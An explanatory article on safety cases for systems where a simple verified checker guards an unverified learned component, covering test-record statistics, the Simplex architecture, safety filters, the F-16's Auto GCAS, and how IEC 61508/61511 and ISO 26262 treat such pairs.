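# Safety cases for systems in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted learned component

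## What is a safety case, and why is a learned component hard to fit into one?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, medical devices, air traffic control and, more recently, driverless cars, usually so that a regulator or the company's own management can decide whether the system may go into service. Some AI developers now write them for their models. Safety cases are hard to write when a neural network or other trained component decides what the system does, because nobody can yet verify such a component the way engineers verify ordinary software. A common answer is to leave the component unverified and add a second, simpler one that can block its actions.

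Safety cases for cars now carry legal weight. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The session record on GlobalAutoRegs shows that a Japanese delegate who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

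### Hazards, risks and safety functions

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. If a boiler's vessel may burst above 10 bar, for example, pressure above 10 bar is the hazard, and the risk depends on how often the pressure would exceed that level and who would be nearby.

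Designers try to remove a hazard first and then control whatever remains. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of fire, designers try to remove the fuel and the sources of ignition. If that is impossible, they install a suppression system, whose failure becomes a new hazard to analyse. In the boiler, the designers might fit a relief valve that opens at 8 bar. Opening that valve in time is a safety function, a task the system must perform to reach or keep a safe state, in which the hazard is absent or acceptably small.

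Engineers grade safety functions by integrity level, which specifies how much risk reduction a function must provide and how rigorously its makers must build it. Industry uses safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with each level allowing roughly a tenth of the dangerous failures allowed by the level below. Carmakers use ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest. High levels take a lot of work to meet, so designers keep the parts that need them small and isolate them from the rest of the system.

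### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has three kinds of ingredient, which Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, define separately. Claims are assertions about a property of the system. Evidence is what justifies them, and may come from the design, the development process, past experience, tests or formal analysis. Arguments link the evidence to the claims. For the boiler, a very small safety case might run:

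- Claim: while this boiler heats water in this plant, its pressure stays below 10 bar.
- Argument: the relief valve opens at 8 bar and releases steam faster than the burner can make it, so the pressure stops rising well short of 10.
- Evidence: the flow calculation, bench tests of the valve at 8 bar, and the yearly inspection records.

Someone who had only the test certificates could not tell whether they mattered. A written argument lets a critic find its weak points. Limescale might jam the valve between inspections, so the case needs a further claim, with its own evidence, that the valve stays free to move. The plant might fit a bigger burner, so the case must state the burner's size as an assumption. The claim is also too absolute. A real case would probably replace it with a figure, such as a probability of failure on demand (the chance that a component fails when it is needed) below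 one in a thousand. Bloomfield and colleagues call this step "concretion", which means making a vague claim precise enough for evidence to support or refute it.

A full-size case combines many such steps into a tree, in which a top claim rests on subclaims that eventually rest on evidence. Engineers often draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols that shows claims as "goals" and evidence as "solutions", with context and assumptions attached at the side. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument holds only where its context and assumptions hold, so the boiler's case would not cover the same boiler on a ship.

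### How engineers verify conventional software

When a computer opens the valve, the engineers begin with requirements, which describe what the system must bring about in the world, such as that the pressure must fall before it reaches 10 bar. They check that a system meeting these requirements would be safe in its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the assumptions about those surroundings as often the most error-prone part of the job. Next, the engineers specify how the software will behave, for instance that it commands the valve to open within 200 milliseconds of any reading above 8 bar. Then programmers write the code.

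Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks: intent, correctness and innocuity. For intent, engineers show that the specification achieves the requirements. For correctness, they show that the code implements the specification. Reviewers compare the code with the specification, analysis tools search for errors such as division by zero, and testers run tests that each trace back to a requirement, so any requirement without a test is easy to spot. For innocuity, engineers show that any part of the program that no requirement calls for, such as the unused parts of a mathematics library, does no harm.

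Testing has a modest role in this scheme. Reviewers can use a test at 8.1 bar to predict what the system will do at 8.2 bar because they have read the code and know that it treats the two readings alike.

### Where this breaks for a neural network

Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a network that finds traffic signs in a car's camera images. A single high-definition frame contains more than six million values. The developers collect images x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …, and assume that some unknown function f maps the images to their labels. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it computes a function h that approximates f. The data set takes the place of a detailed specification. As McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) put it in *The Safety of Autonomy*, "the objectives are not directly defined".

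After this change, the car must still stop at stop signs, and developers can derive a requirement on the network from that, perhaps a minimum detection rate at a given distance. But nobody can write the more detailed specification that would come next, stating which arrangements of six million values amount to a stop sign behind a branch at dusk. If someone could, there would be little reason to train a network. Without that specification, the engineers cannot carry out the intent task, and they have nothing to compare the network with when checking correctness.

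Reviewers can and should still read the code that runs the network. When Bloomfield and colleagues analysed YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, they found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and missing checks that could lead the program to load wrong but plausible weights. But the behaviour that matters for safety comes from the weights. There may be millions or billions of them, and no reviewer can match a weight to a requirement, so the innocuity task, taken literally, would extend to the entire network.

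Researchers can prove mathematically that some networks give the same label to an input x and to every input in a small neighbourhood of x. Bloomfield and colleagues object that the size of the neighbourhood is arbitrary and that nobody can list in advance every x a self-driving car will meet. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, by 2024 such guarantees had scaled only to relatively simple systems, far simpler than a self-driving car's object detector. They also think stability is the wrong target, because a car needs accurate perception and a network that consistently reads a 30 mph sign as 60 is still stable.

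Neural networks are easy to test, but each test provides weaker evidence than it would for ordinary code. A network's answer can change when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice, so a correct answer on one image is weak evidence that the network will be right about similar images.

Paterson and colleagues developed AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for the learned component itself, with separate arguments about its scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. They designed it mainly for networks such as image classifiers, not for large language models. The method restores much of the lost traceability because a reviewer can find out, for example, who decided to include so few night scenes in the data, and why. But good data and careful training do not by themselves establish how rarely the network fails. To establish that, developers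 must test it on inputs it has not seen before, and the amount of testing required becomes the problem.

### How much a clean test record can prove

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per unit of exposure, where the unit may be a mile or an hour. The chance of seeing no failure in T units is e^(−λT). If testers have in fact seen none, they can rule out any λ high enough to have made such a clean record improbable. For a chosen confidence C, they reject every rate for which the chance of a clean record is below 1 − C. The highest rate left standing satisfies

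e^(−λT) = 1 − C, which gives λ = −ln(1 − C) / T.

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the upper bound on the failure rate after T units of exposure without failure is about 3/T. Demonstrating a rate no higher than r therefore takes about 3/r units of exposure if there are no failures, or about 4.7/r if there is one.

The table applies the rule to several targets. The crash and injury rates are those of American drivers in 2013, and the cars run day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

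| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free exposure at 95% confidence | Time with 100 copies on test |
|---|---|---|
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 26 days |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 65 days |
| 1 death per 100 million miles | 300 million miles | 14 years |
| 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

The last row comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the service life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into about one failure per billion hours.

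*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is the classic statement of the limit for software. For a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, Butler and Finelli calculated that testers should expect to wait over a million years for the first failure if they run one copy, and 114 years if they run ten thousand. They also considered whether fixing bugs during testing would help. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had fallen from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended that trend to the level a flight system needs and found that 23 bugs would have to be fixed, and that finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the reliability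 anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Retraining a network after each failure does not obviously avoid this problem, because it may change the network's behaviour on any input. Tests of the old version therefore count as evidence for the new one only if someone can argue that the two behave alike.

The standard reference for cars is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. Based on the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death just to show that they are probably no worse than human drivers. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

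Commercial service has since produced mileage on the first of these scales. By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study of about 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026), found 1.28 crashes of any kind per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Driving can therefore provide enough evidence to compare rates of common crashes, much as Kalra and Paddock expected. It has not done so for deaths, because the zero-failure bound applies only to miles without a death, Waymo's published crash categories combine deaths with serious injuries, and the total mileage is about 3% of what a precise estimate would take. The cars also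 drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

This record also came after the cars were already carrying passengers, whereas a safety case has to persuade people beforehand. Waymo makes the same distinction, basing its claim to be safe enough on a safety case it prepares before release and using the crash statistics to check that case afterwards.

### Moving the burden of proof

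A good objection to this arithmetic is that aircraft get certified without three billion hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that verification comes first and leaves engineers with, say, 95% confidence that the software contains no dangerous fault. Given that confidence, n hours without failure can justify expecting about another 10n failure-free hours. With no prior knowledge, the same record gives only about even odds of getting through another n. Certification can also proceed in stages. If the few aircraft flying in the first year will accumulate 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin, and that year's experience supports the next. In December 2025, a contributor to the System Safety mailing list's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread argued similarly against Kalra and Paddock that nobody would develop a car without abundant precautions, so the sensible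 question is how much the driving adds to the confidence its makers already had.

The objection is sound, so a well-understood car would need fewer than 275 million miles. But it applies less to a learned component, because the aircraft engineers' prior confidence comes from knowing why their software behaves as it does. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for the tenfold multiplier at all.

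They prefer to rest the safety claim on something people do understand. The learned component, or doer, proposes actions, and a conventional component, the checker, can block or replace them before they cause harm. A neural network could run the boiler's burner in whatever way saves most fuel, and if the relief valve can cope with the burner at full power, the safety case would need no evidence about the network. The checker is small enough to specify, review and test in the ordinary way, and its reliability target can be much easier to demonstrate. For a checker that may fail at most once in a thousand demands, the same 95% bound requires about 3,000 representative demands without a failure, which is feasible on a test rig.

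## How does a checker allow the main component to go unverified?

The boiler's relief valve can wait until the pressure reaches 8 bar and still act in time. Vehicles and aircraft have momentum, so waiting until trouble is visible may leave no time to prevent a crash. Their checker must act while the fallback (the action or controller that takes over from the doer) can still work. The central design problem is working out how late the checker can act.

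### The Simplex architecture

The best-known solution is Simplex, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University described in a 1996 technical report. Karsai, in *Autonomy and Safe Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "an old idea" and presents the doer-checker pair as its version for machine learning. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe its parts:

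- The advanced controller is the doer. It normally runs the system, and its designers aim for performance, such as speed or fuel economy.
- The baseline controller is the fallback. Engineers certify in advance that it keeps the system safe.
- The decision module is the checker, which engineers also certify in advance. It monitors the system and hands control to the fallback when the doer is about to cause a violation.

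Designers need two sets of states to decide when to switch to the fallback. A state lists whatever matters for safety, such as position and speed. The safe region contains every state in which the harm has not happened. The recovery region is the smaller set of states from which the fallback, if it took over now, would keep the system in the safe region from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the safe region because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the recovery region because no brakes could stop it in time.

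The checker passes on a command only if the fallback will still work afterwards. Let x be the current state, u the command that the doer proposes, F(x, u) the state one control cycle later, and R the recovery region. At every cycle, the checker computes F(x, u). It passes u on if the result lies in R and otherwise sends the fallback's command. The system must also stay safe partway through the cycle, which Phan and colleagues treat as a separate condition.

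Suppose the system starts in R. If the checker admits the command, the next state is in R because the checker has confirmed it. If the checker rejects the command, the fallback acts, and it keeps the system in R from any state in R. Either way, the system is still in R at the next cycle, where the same reasoning applies. This argument doesn't depend on how the doer picked u, so the doer could be a neural network, a human pilot or a random number generator.

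The engineers must instead verify the fallback, the switch, the calculation of R, the model F and the measurement of x. They must also enforce a no-bypass rule, which requires everything the doer does to pass through the checker. Ordinary verification methods suit most of these, although the measurement of x is difficult to verify when the sensors rely on a neural network.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the checker gets no harder as the doer grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the doer changes. A developer can therefore retrain the network without losing the evidence for the checker. But Hobbs and colleagues intend the checker to add to some existing confidence in the doer, not replace it. The proof covers only the harms used to define the safe region, so a checker that prevents collisions with walls won't stop the doer from running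 red lights.

### A delivery vehicle approaching an obstacle

Take a delivery vehicle that drives at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback brakes in a straight line at 4 m/s², after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking, the vehicle needs

vt + v²/(2a) = 8 × 0.3 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 2.4 + 8 = 10.4 metres

to stop. The checker cannot wait until its sensors show 10.4 metres, however. The sensors may overstate the distance by up to 1 metre. The checker also tests commands only every 0.1 seconds, and the vehicle covers another 0.8 metres in that time. If the doer is holding its speed, the checker must therefore act at a measured distance of 12.2 metres. The table repeats the sum for two other speeds.

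| | 4 m/s | 8 m/s | 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, 0.3 s | 1.2 m | 2.4 m | 3.6 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 2.0 m | 8.0 m | 18.0 m |
| Sensing error | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| One control cycle, 0.1 s | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 1.2 m |
| Checker must act at | 4.6 m | 12.2 m | 23.8 m |

The checker's decision also depends on what the doer proposes. Suppose the measured distance is 12.5 metres. If the doer proposes to hold 8 m/s, at least 10.7 metres will remain after one cycle, which is enough to stop, so the checker passes the command. If it proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the vehicle will be doing 8.2 m/s after one cycle and will need 10.9 metres to stop, so the checker brakes instead.

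Some checkers ignore the proposal and assume that the doer might issue any command until the next check. If the motor can accelerate the vehicle by at most 2 m/s², such a checker must always act at about 12.7 metres when the vehicle is travelling at 8 m/s. This can be half a metre earlier than if it used the proposal, but the checker needs no access to the doer's output.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to calculate it. If a wet road halves the braking to 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 20.2 metres to stop, allowances included. A checker still set to 12.2 metres could let it hit the obstacle at 5.7 m/s. The safety case must therefore support the braking figure with its own evidence, such as brake tests, and limit the vehicle to roads and weather in which the figure holds, known as the operational design domain.

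The same reasoning works for hazards other than collisions. Phan and colleagues proved that a small ground rover would never run out of power. Its fallback is to drive back to the last power station it visited. Since the return trip uses no more energy than the outward one, the checker can use the energy spent so far to determine when the rover must turn back. This holds only if the rover's navigation software switches to its own fallback at the same moment, because its normal controller is not guaranteed to stay within that energy budget, so Phan and colleagues coordinated the two switches.

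### Working out the recovery region

For a vehicle braking in a straight line, one formula gives the whole recovery region in advance. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the calculation may become intractable for complex systems, and that available methods may find only a small part of the true region. If so, the checker will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

Designers can instead have the checker test one state at a time while the system runs. The checker simulates what would happen if the fallback took over after the proposed command. The simulation can be short, provided it ends in a state that engineers have already shown to be safe indefinitely, such as a car stopped in a safe place, a fixed-wing aircraft flying in circles, or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. This approach handles changing surroundings better, but the simulation gets less accurate the further ahead it runs.

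Designers must also decide when the doer gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, control may switch back and forth, which wears out machinery and jolts passengers. Some designs therefore keep the fallback in charge for a fixed time, or until a human operator has looked at the problem.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A safety filter avoids the abrupt switch by changing the doer's command only as much as safety requires. Designers often build one from a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the recovery region and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

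dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the designers choose. Deep inside the region h is large, and the doer has plenty of freedom. At the edge h is zero and may not fall any further, so the system cannot leave. Among all the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the doer's.

For the delivery vehicle, leaving out delays and sensing error, h is the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance, or d − v²/(2a). The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at whatever acceleration u the vehicle applies. Putting both into the condition gives

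u ≤ −a + aγh/v.

With γ at 1 per second, a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s may hold its speed 16 metres from the obstacle but may not accelerate. At the same speed, it would have to brake at 2 m/s² or harder at 12 metres, and at the full 4 m/s² at 8 metres. A switching checker with the same simplifications would not override the doer until 8 metres, and would then brake as hard as it could. The filter therefore intervenes sooner but more gently. Raising γ makes it intervene later and brake more sharply.

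Filters also take more computation than switches, and they must time their interventions carefully when unnecessary ones would cause problems. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) addresses this timing problem for aircraft by adapting the barrier function's behaviour to the flight conditions, so that it does not interfere needlessly with the pilot.

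When the doer chooses from a list of actions, such as turning left or waiting, researchers often call the filter a shield. The shield removes every action that would lead out of the recovery region, and the doer chooses among the rest. Researchers also use shields during reinforcement learning, to prevent damage while a system learns by trial and error.

### Checking the fallback while the system runs

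Traditional Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe, and for many systems nobody has a direct way to construct one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. In their design, each cycle runs as follows:

1. The doer proposes a command.
2. A second unverified controller adds a plan for reaching safety after that command.
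3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the system is partly unpredictable, the module computes all the states that it might reach.
4. If the sequence stays safe indefinitely, the decision module stores it and carries out its first command. If not, the module carries out the next command of the sequence it stored earlier.

For the delivery vehicle, a stored sequence might be to hold speed for one cycle, brake to a halt and stay there. The second controller could also be a neural network that proposes steering into an empty lane. A checker that can only brake would already have intervened by 11 metres from the obstacle, but the decision module could let the vehicle continue at that distance if the swerve passed the simulation.

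Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as it starts with a safe stored sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The proof again goes cycle by cycle and relies on a safe sequence always being stored. The system also stays safe if a simulation takes too long, because it can use the stored sequence.

A decision module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the doer keeps control throughout if each of its commands leaves some safe way out, the second controller always finds one, and the decision module always accepts it. How often real controllers meet those conditions has to be tested. In one test, neural networks steered simulated F-16 fighters across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew them without the decision module, but with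 it, 15 aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart.

The design depends on an accurate model of the system, but Mehmood and colleagues argue that the usual proofs about a fallback do too. The design also needs more computing time, because the decision module must finish its simulation within a control cycle. Otherwise, it will keep overriding the main component even when that component has done nothing wrong.

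### Auto GCAS on the F-16

In the best-documented success of this architecture, the component being checked is a human pilot. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilots may have passed out in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way was up, or focused too long on a target. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to take over in such cases. It entered service in late 2014.

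Auto GCAS is a switching checker that works by simulation. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path plus a safety buffer meets the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The designers chose this single fixed manoeuvre over computing the best escape each time. They could verify it in advance, and pilots already knew it from training.

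In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS brought the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Preventing collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off, and they then lose all its protection. During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

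To decide what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. An intervention inside that limit counts as nuisance-free because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. All the system's allowances for error therefore have to fit into 1.5 seconds. The delivery vehicle's designers would face a similar constraint, because every metre they add to the 12.2 metres makes the checker more likely to brake when the doer was about to brake anyway.

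To avoid doing harm, Auto GCAS also shuts down when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Given a wrong reading of the aircraft's attitude, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system may turn itself off when it might not improve safety. This policy is sensible when the doer is a trained pilot, who will usually fly on without trouble. In a safety case that relies on the checker because nobody can show that the doer is safe, the loss of a critical sensor must trigger the fallback instead.

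Flight tests covered more than 141 hours and 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. If every recovery had succeeded, we could say with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand was below about one in 530 for dives like those in the tests.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and adds that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The saves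 are good evidence that the checker works when pilots need it, but confirming the 98% would also require a count of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway.

This architecture suits the F-16 unusually well because pulling up nearly always leads to open sky. Cars have a less reliable fallback, because stopping in the wrong place can cause harm.

### Learned planners in production vehicles

Engineers now want to put checkers around much larger learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots. Some vehicles on the road already combine a learned planner with a separate safety layer, but their makers publish few details.

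The Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses NVIDIA's driving software, is one example. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes an AI system that handles driving from end to end and a "classical safety stack" that runs in parallel, both part of NVIDIA's wider Halos safety programme. Kani does not explain how the car chooses between them. TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) quotes a brief explanation that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, gave in January. He said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when confidence is low.

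A Simplex checker, by contrast, switches when the fallback is about to become useless, which it can calculate from quantities such as speed and distance. Confidence is only an estimate of how well the doer is handling the situation, and a neural network can have high confidence in a wrong output. If the evaluator used confidence alone, the safety case would need evidence that confidence reliably drops before the car gets into danger. The CLA's safety also depends on its human driver, who must supervise the car at all times because it offers Level 2 assistance, as GB News' *Nvidia debuts revolutionary self-driving technology* (2026) notes.

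Waymo's robotaxis have no such driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates possible trajectories for the car and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies them. This is closer to the doer-checker pattern, because the layer examines what the learned model proposes. But Waymo does not disclose whether the layer is conventional software, or what the car does when the layer rejects a trajectory.

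The layer may also depend partly on the doer. Waymo describes the underlying model as producing both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If the model overlooked a pedestrian, both could be wrong, and the layer might miss the error unless it had another source of information. Waymo doesn't rely on the layer alone, however. It also tests changes to the learned model in simulation before releasing them.

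## What do industrial and automotive standards accept as an argument for such a pair?

Assessors usually judge a doer-checker pair against a functional safety standard, which sets rules for preventing harm from faulty electrical and programmable equipment. The main standards were not written with neural networks in mind. But process engineers have long run plants with controllers not built to a safety standard, and their rules for those plants fit a learned doer fairly well.

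### Process plants

Refineries and chemical works follow IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Such a plant has a basic process control system, the doer, which keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at their normal values. It also has a safety instrumented system, the checker, which shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers must build the safety system to an integrity level. They need not do so for the control system, but they can then claim very little risk reduction from it in the safety case.

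Ed Marszal, who works on the standard's committees, explains in a podcast from his consultancy Kenexis that designers may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a protective function in the control system. They must therefore assume that the function fails at least once in every ten demands.

Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and may burst, which in a refinery can release flammable or toxic gas at high pressure. The control system can turn the burner down to a minimum flame, so the operators avoid a slow restart. If that fails, the safety system puts the flame out.

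If the flow stops once in 10 years and the plant can tolerate one burst tube in 20,000 years, the protective functions must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000. The minimum flame provides a factor of 10, so the safety system must provide the remaining 200, which means it may fail once in 200 demands. Marszal advises against crediting a control loop with stopping trouble that it caused. If a fault in the loop that turns the burner down also stopped the flow, the safety system would therefore have to provide the full factor of 2,000. A learned doer is normally in the same position as that faulty loop, because the checker has to catch the doer's own mistakes.

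These factors correspond to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
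| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The heater needs a SIL 2 safety system in the first case and SIL 3 in the second. The last column applies to safety functions that have to act more than about once a year, according to guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. A learned doer could easily need its checker to intervene every week, which would move the checker into that column.

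Engineers calculate how often the hardware will fail, but they seldom measure software against the standard's failure-rate bands. Instead, they follow the development methods that the standard prescribes for the required safety level, and the assessor accepts this in place of a measured failure rate. A learned component cannot reach a safety level this way, because many of the prescribed methods need a detailed specification, which it lacks.

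HSE also limits how reliable anyone may assume the doer to be. A control system that is not built for safety must be assumed to fail dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. Developers of a learned doer would still need evidence for a rate that low. By the rule for clean test records, they would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. They could instead assume that the doer fails much more often and build a better checker.

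A person who responds to alarms also gets little credit. HSE assumes that an operator fails to act correctly once in ten demands, or once in a hundred if designers have taken exceptional care over the alarms, instructions and training.

All of this depends on the two systems failing separately. HSE's guidance covers shared power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures, any of which could disable both. People can also cause both to fail. The 61508 Association (2023) warns that with an integrated product, the same team may engineer, modify and maintain both systems. It points to the separate teams, documents and procedures that IEC 61511 calls for.

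IEC 61508 also lists the doer-checker pair as a software technique, called "diverse monitor". The monitor is a separate program, written to its own specification, which ensures that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". The standard recommends this technique for SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends it for SIL 4 if the monitor has its own computer. The same table advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The 2010 edition thus discourages AI in the checker but does not rule it out in the doer.

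Developers cannot reach a high safety integrity level (SIL) just by combining weak checkers. Analog Devices' *Is Implementing Diverse Software Worth the Effort?* explains that combining two elements can raise the level developers may claim by at most one, so two SIL 1 programs reach SIL 2 at best. The post suggests that the committee may have set this limit because it feared hidden common causes of failure, such as a shared software tool.

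### ASIL decomposition in cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. They grade each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Automated driving tends to score badly on all three, especially when there is no driver. Its main functions will therefore probably need ASIL D, the strictest level, as Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*. They find it hard to see how current practice could assure a learned driving system at that level.

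The standard lets engineers divide the burden through ASIL decomposition. The definition that Microchip's *System Design Approach* quotes from ISO 26262 involves assigning redundant safety requirements to elements "with sufficient independence", so that the engineers can build some of those elements to a lower level. There are three ways to split ASIL D:

- ASIL C(D) and ASIL A(D)
- ASIL B(D) and ASIL B(D)
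- ASIL D(D) and QM(D)

The letter in brackets records the original level, because engineers must still integrate and test the combined system to that level. An element graded QM (quality management) has no integrity level and needs only the quality procedures that a carmaker would apply to any component.

A learned doer cannot realistically use the first two splits, because even ASIL A would require a specification and a way to verify the network against it. The split into QM and ASIL D therefore formally permits an unverified doer: the carmaker builds the doer to its usual quality standards and the checker, with its fallback, to ASIL D.

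ISO 26262 allows a safety requirement to be split between two components only if each can meet the original requirement by itself. When an ASIL D requirement is split into D for the checker and QM for the learned component, engineers must still build the checker to full ASIL D, as if it were the only protection against an accident. Random hardware failures across the pair must also stay within the ASIL D target of less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

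For a requirement such as "do not hit pedestrians", the checker must detect pedestrians to ASIL D. In 2021 this was far beyond learned perception. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, thought it plausible to claim that a tracker using the technology of the time could identify 80% of pedestrians visible for at least a second. A checker that missed one pedestrian in five would fall short even of SIL 1. Detectors have improved since, but if the checker relies on a neural network, developers still have to justify that network. The split is most useful when simple sensors can measure the hazard, as they can for a wall or a vehicle ahead.

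Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, accept that a conventional monitor and switch take the AI component off the safety-critical path. But they think the approach suits only a rather small class of systems and is not "future proof", because highly autonomous systems keep learning and operate in environments that nobody can fully describe in advance. Their objection is strongest for a car that can go anywhere, while a slow delivery vehicle on fixed routes probably belongs to the class they allow.

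ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. A network that works as its developers built it but overlooks a cyclist has not malfunctioned in this sense, so carmakers use a companion standard, ISO 21448, for such cases.

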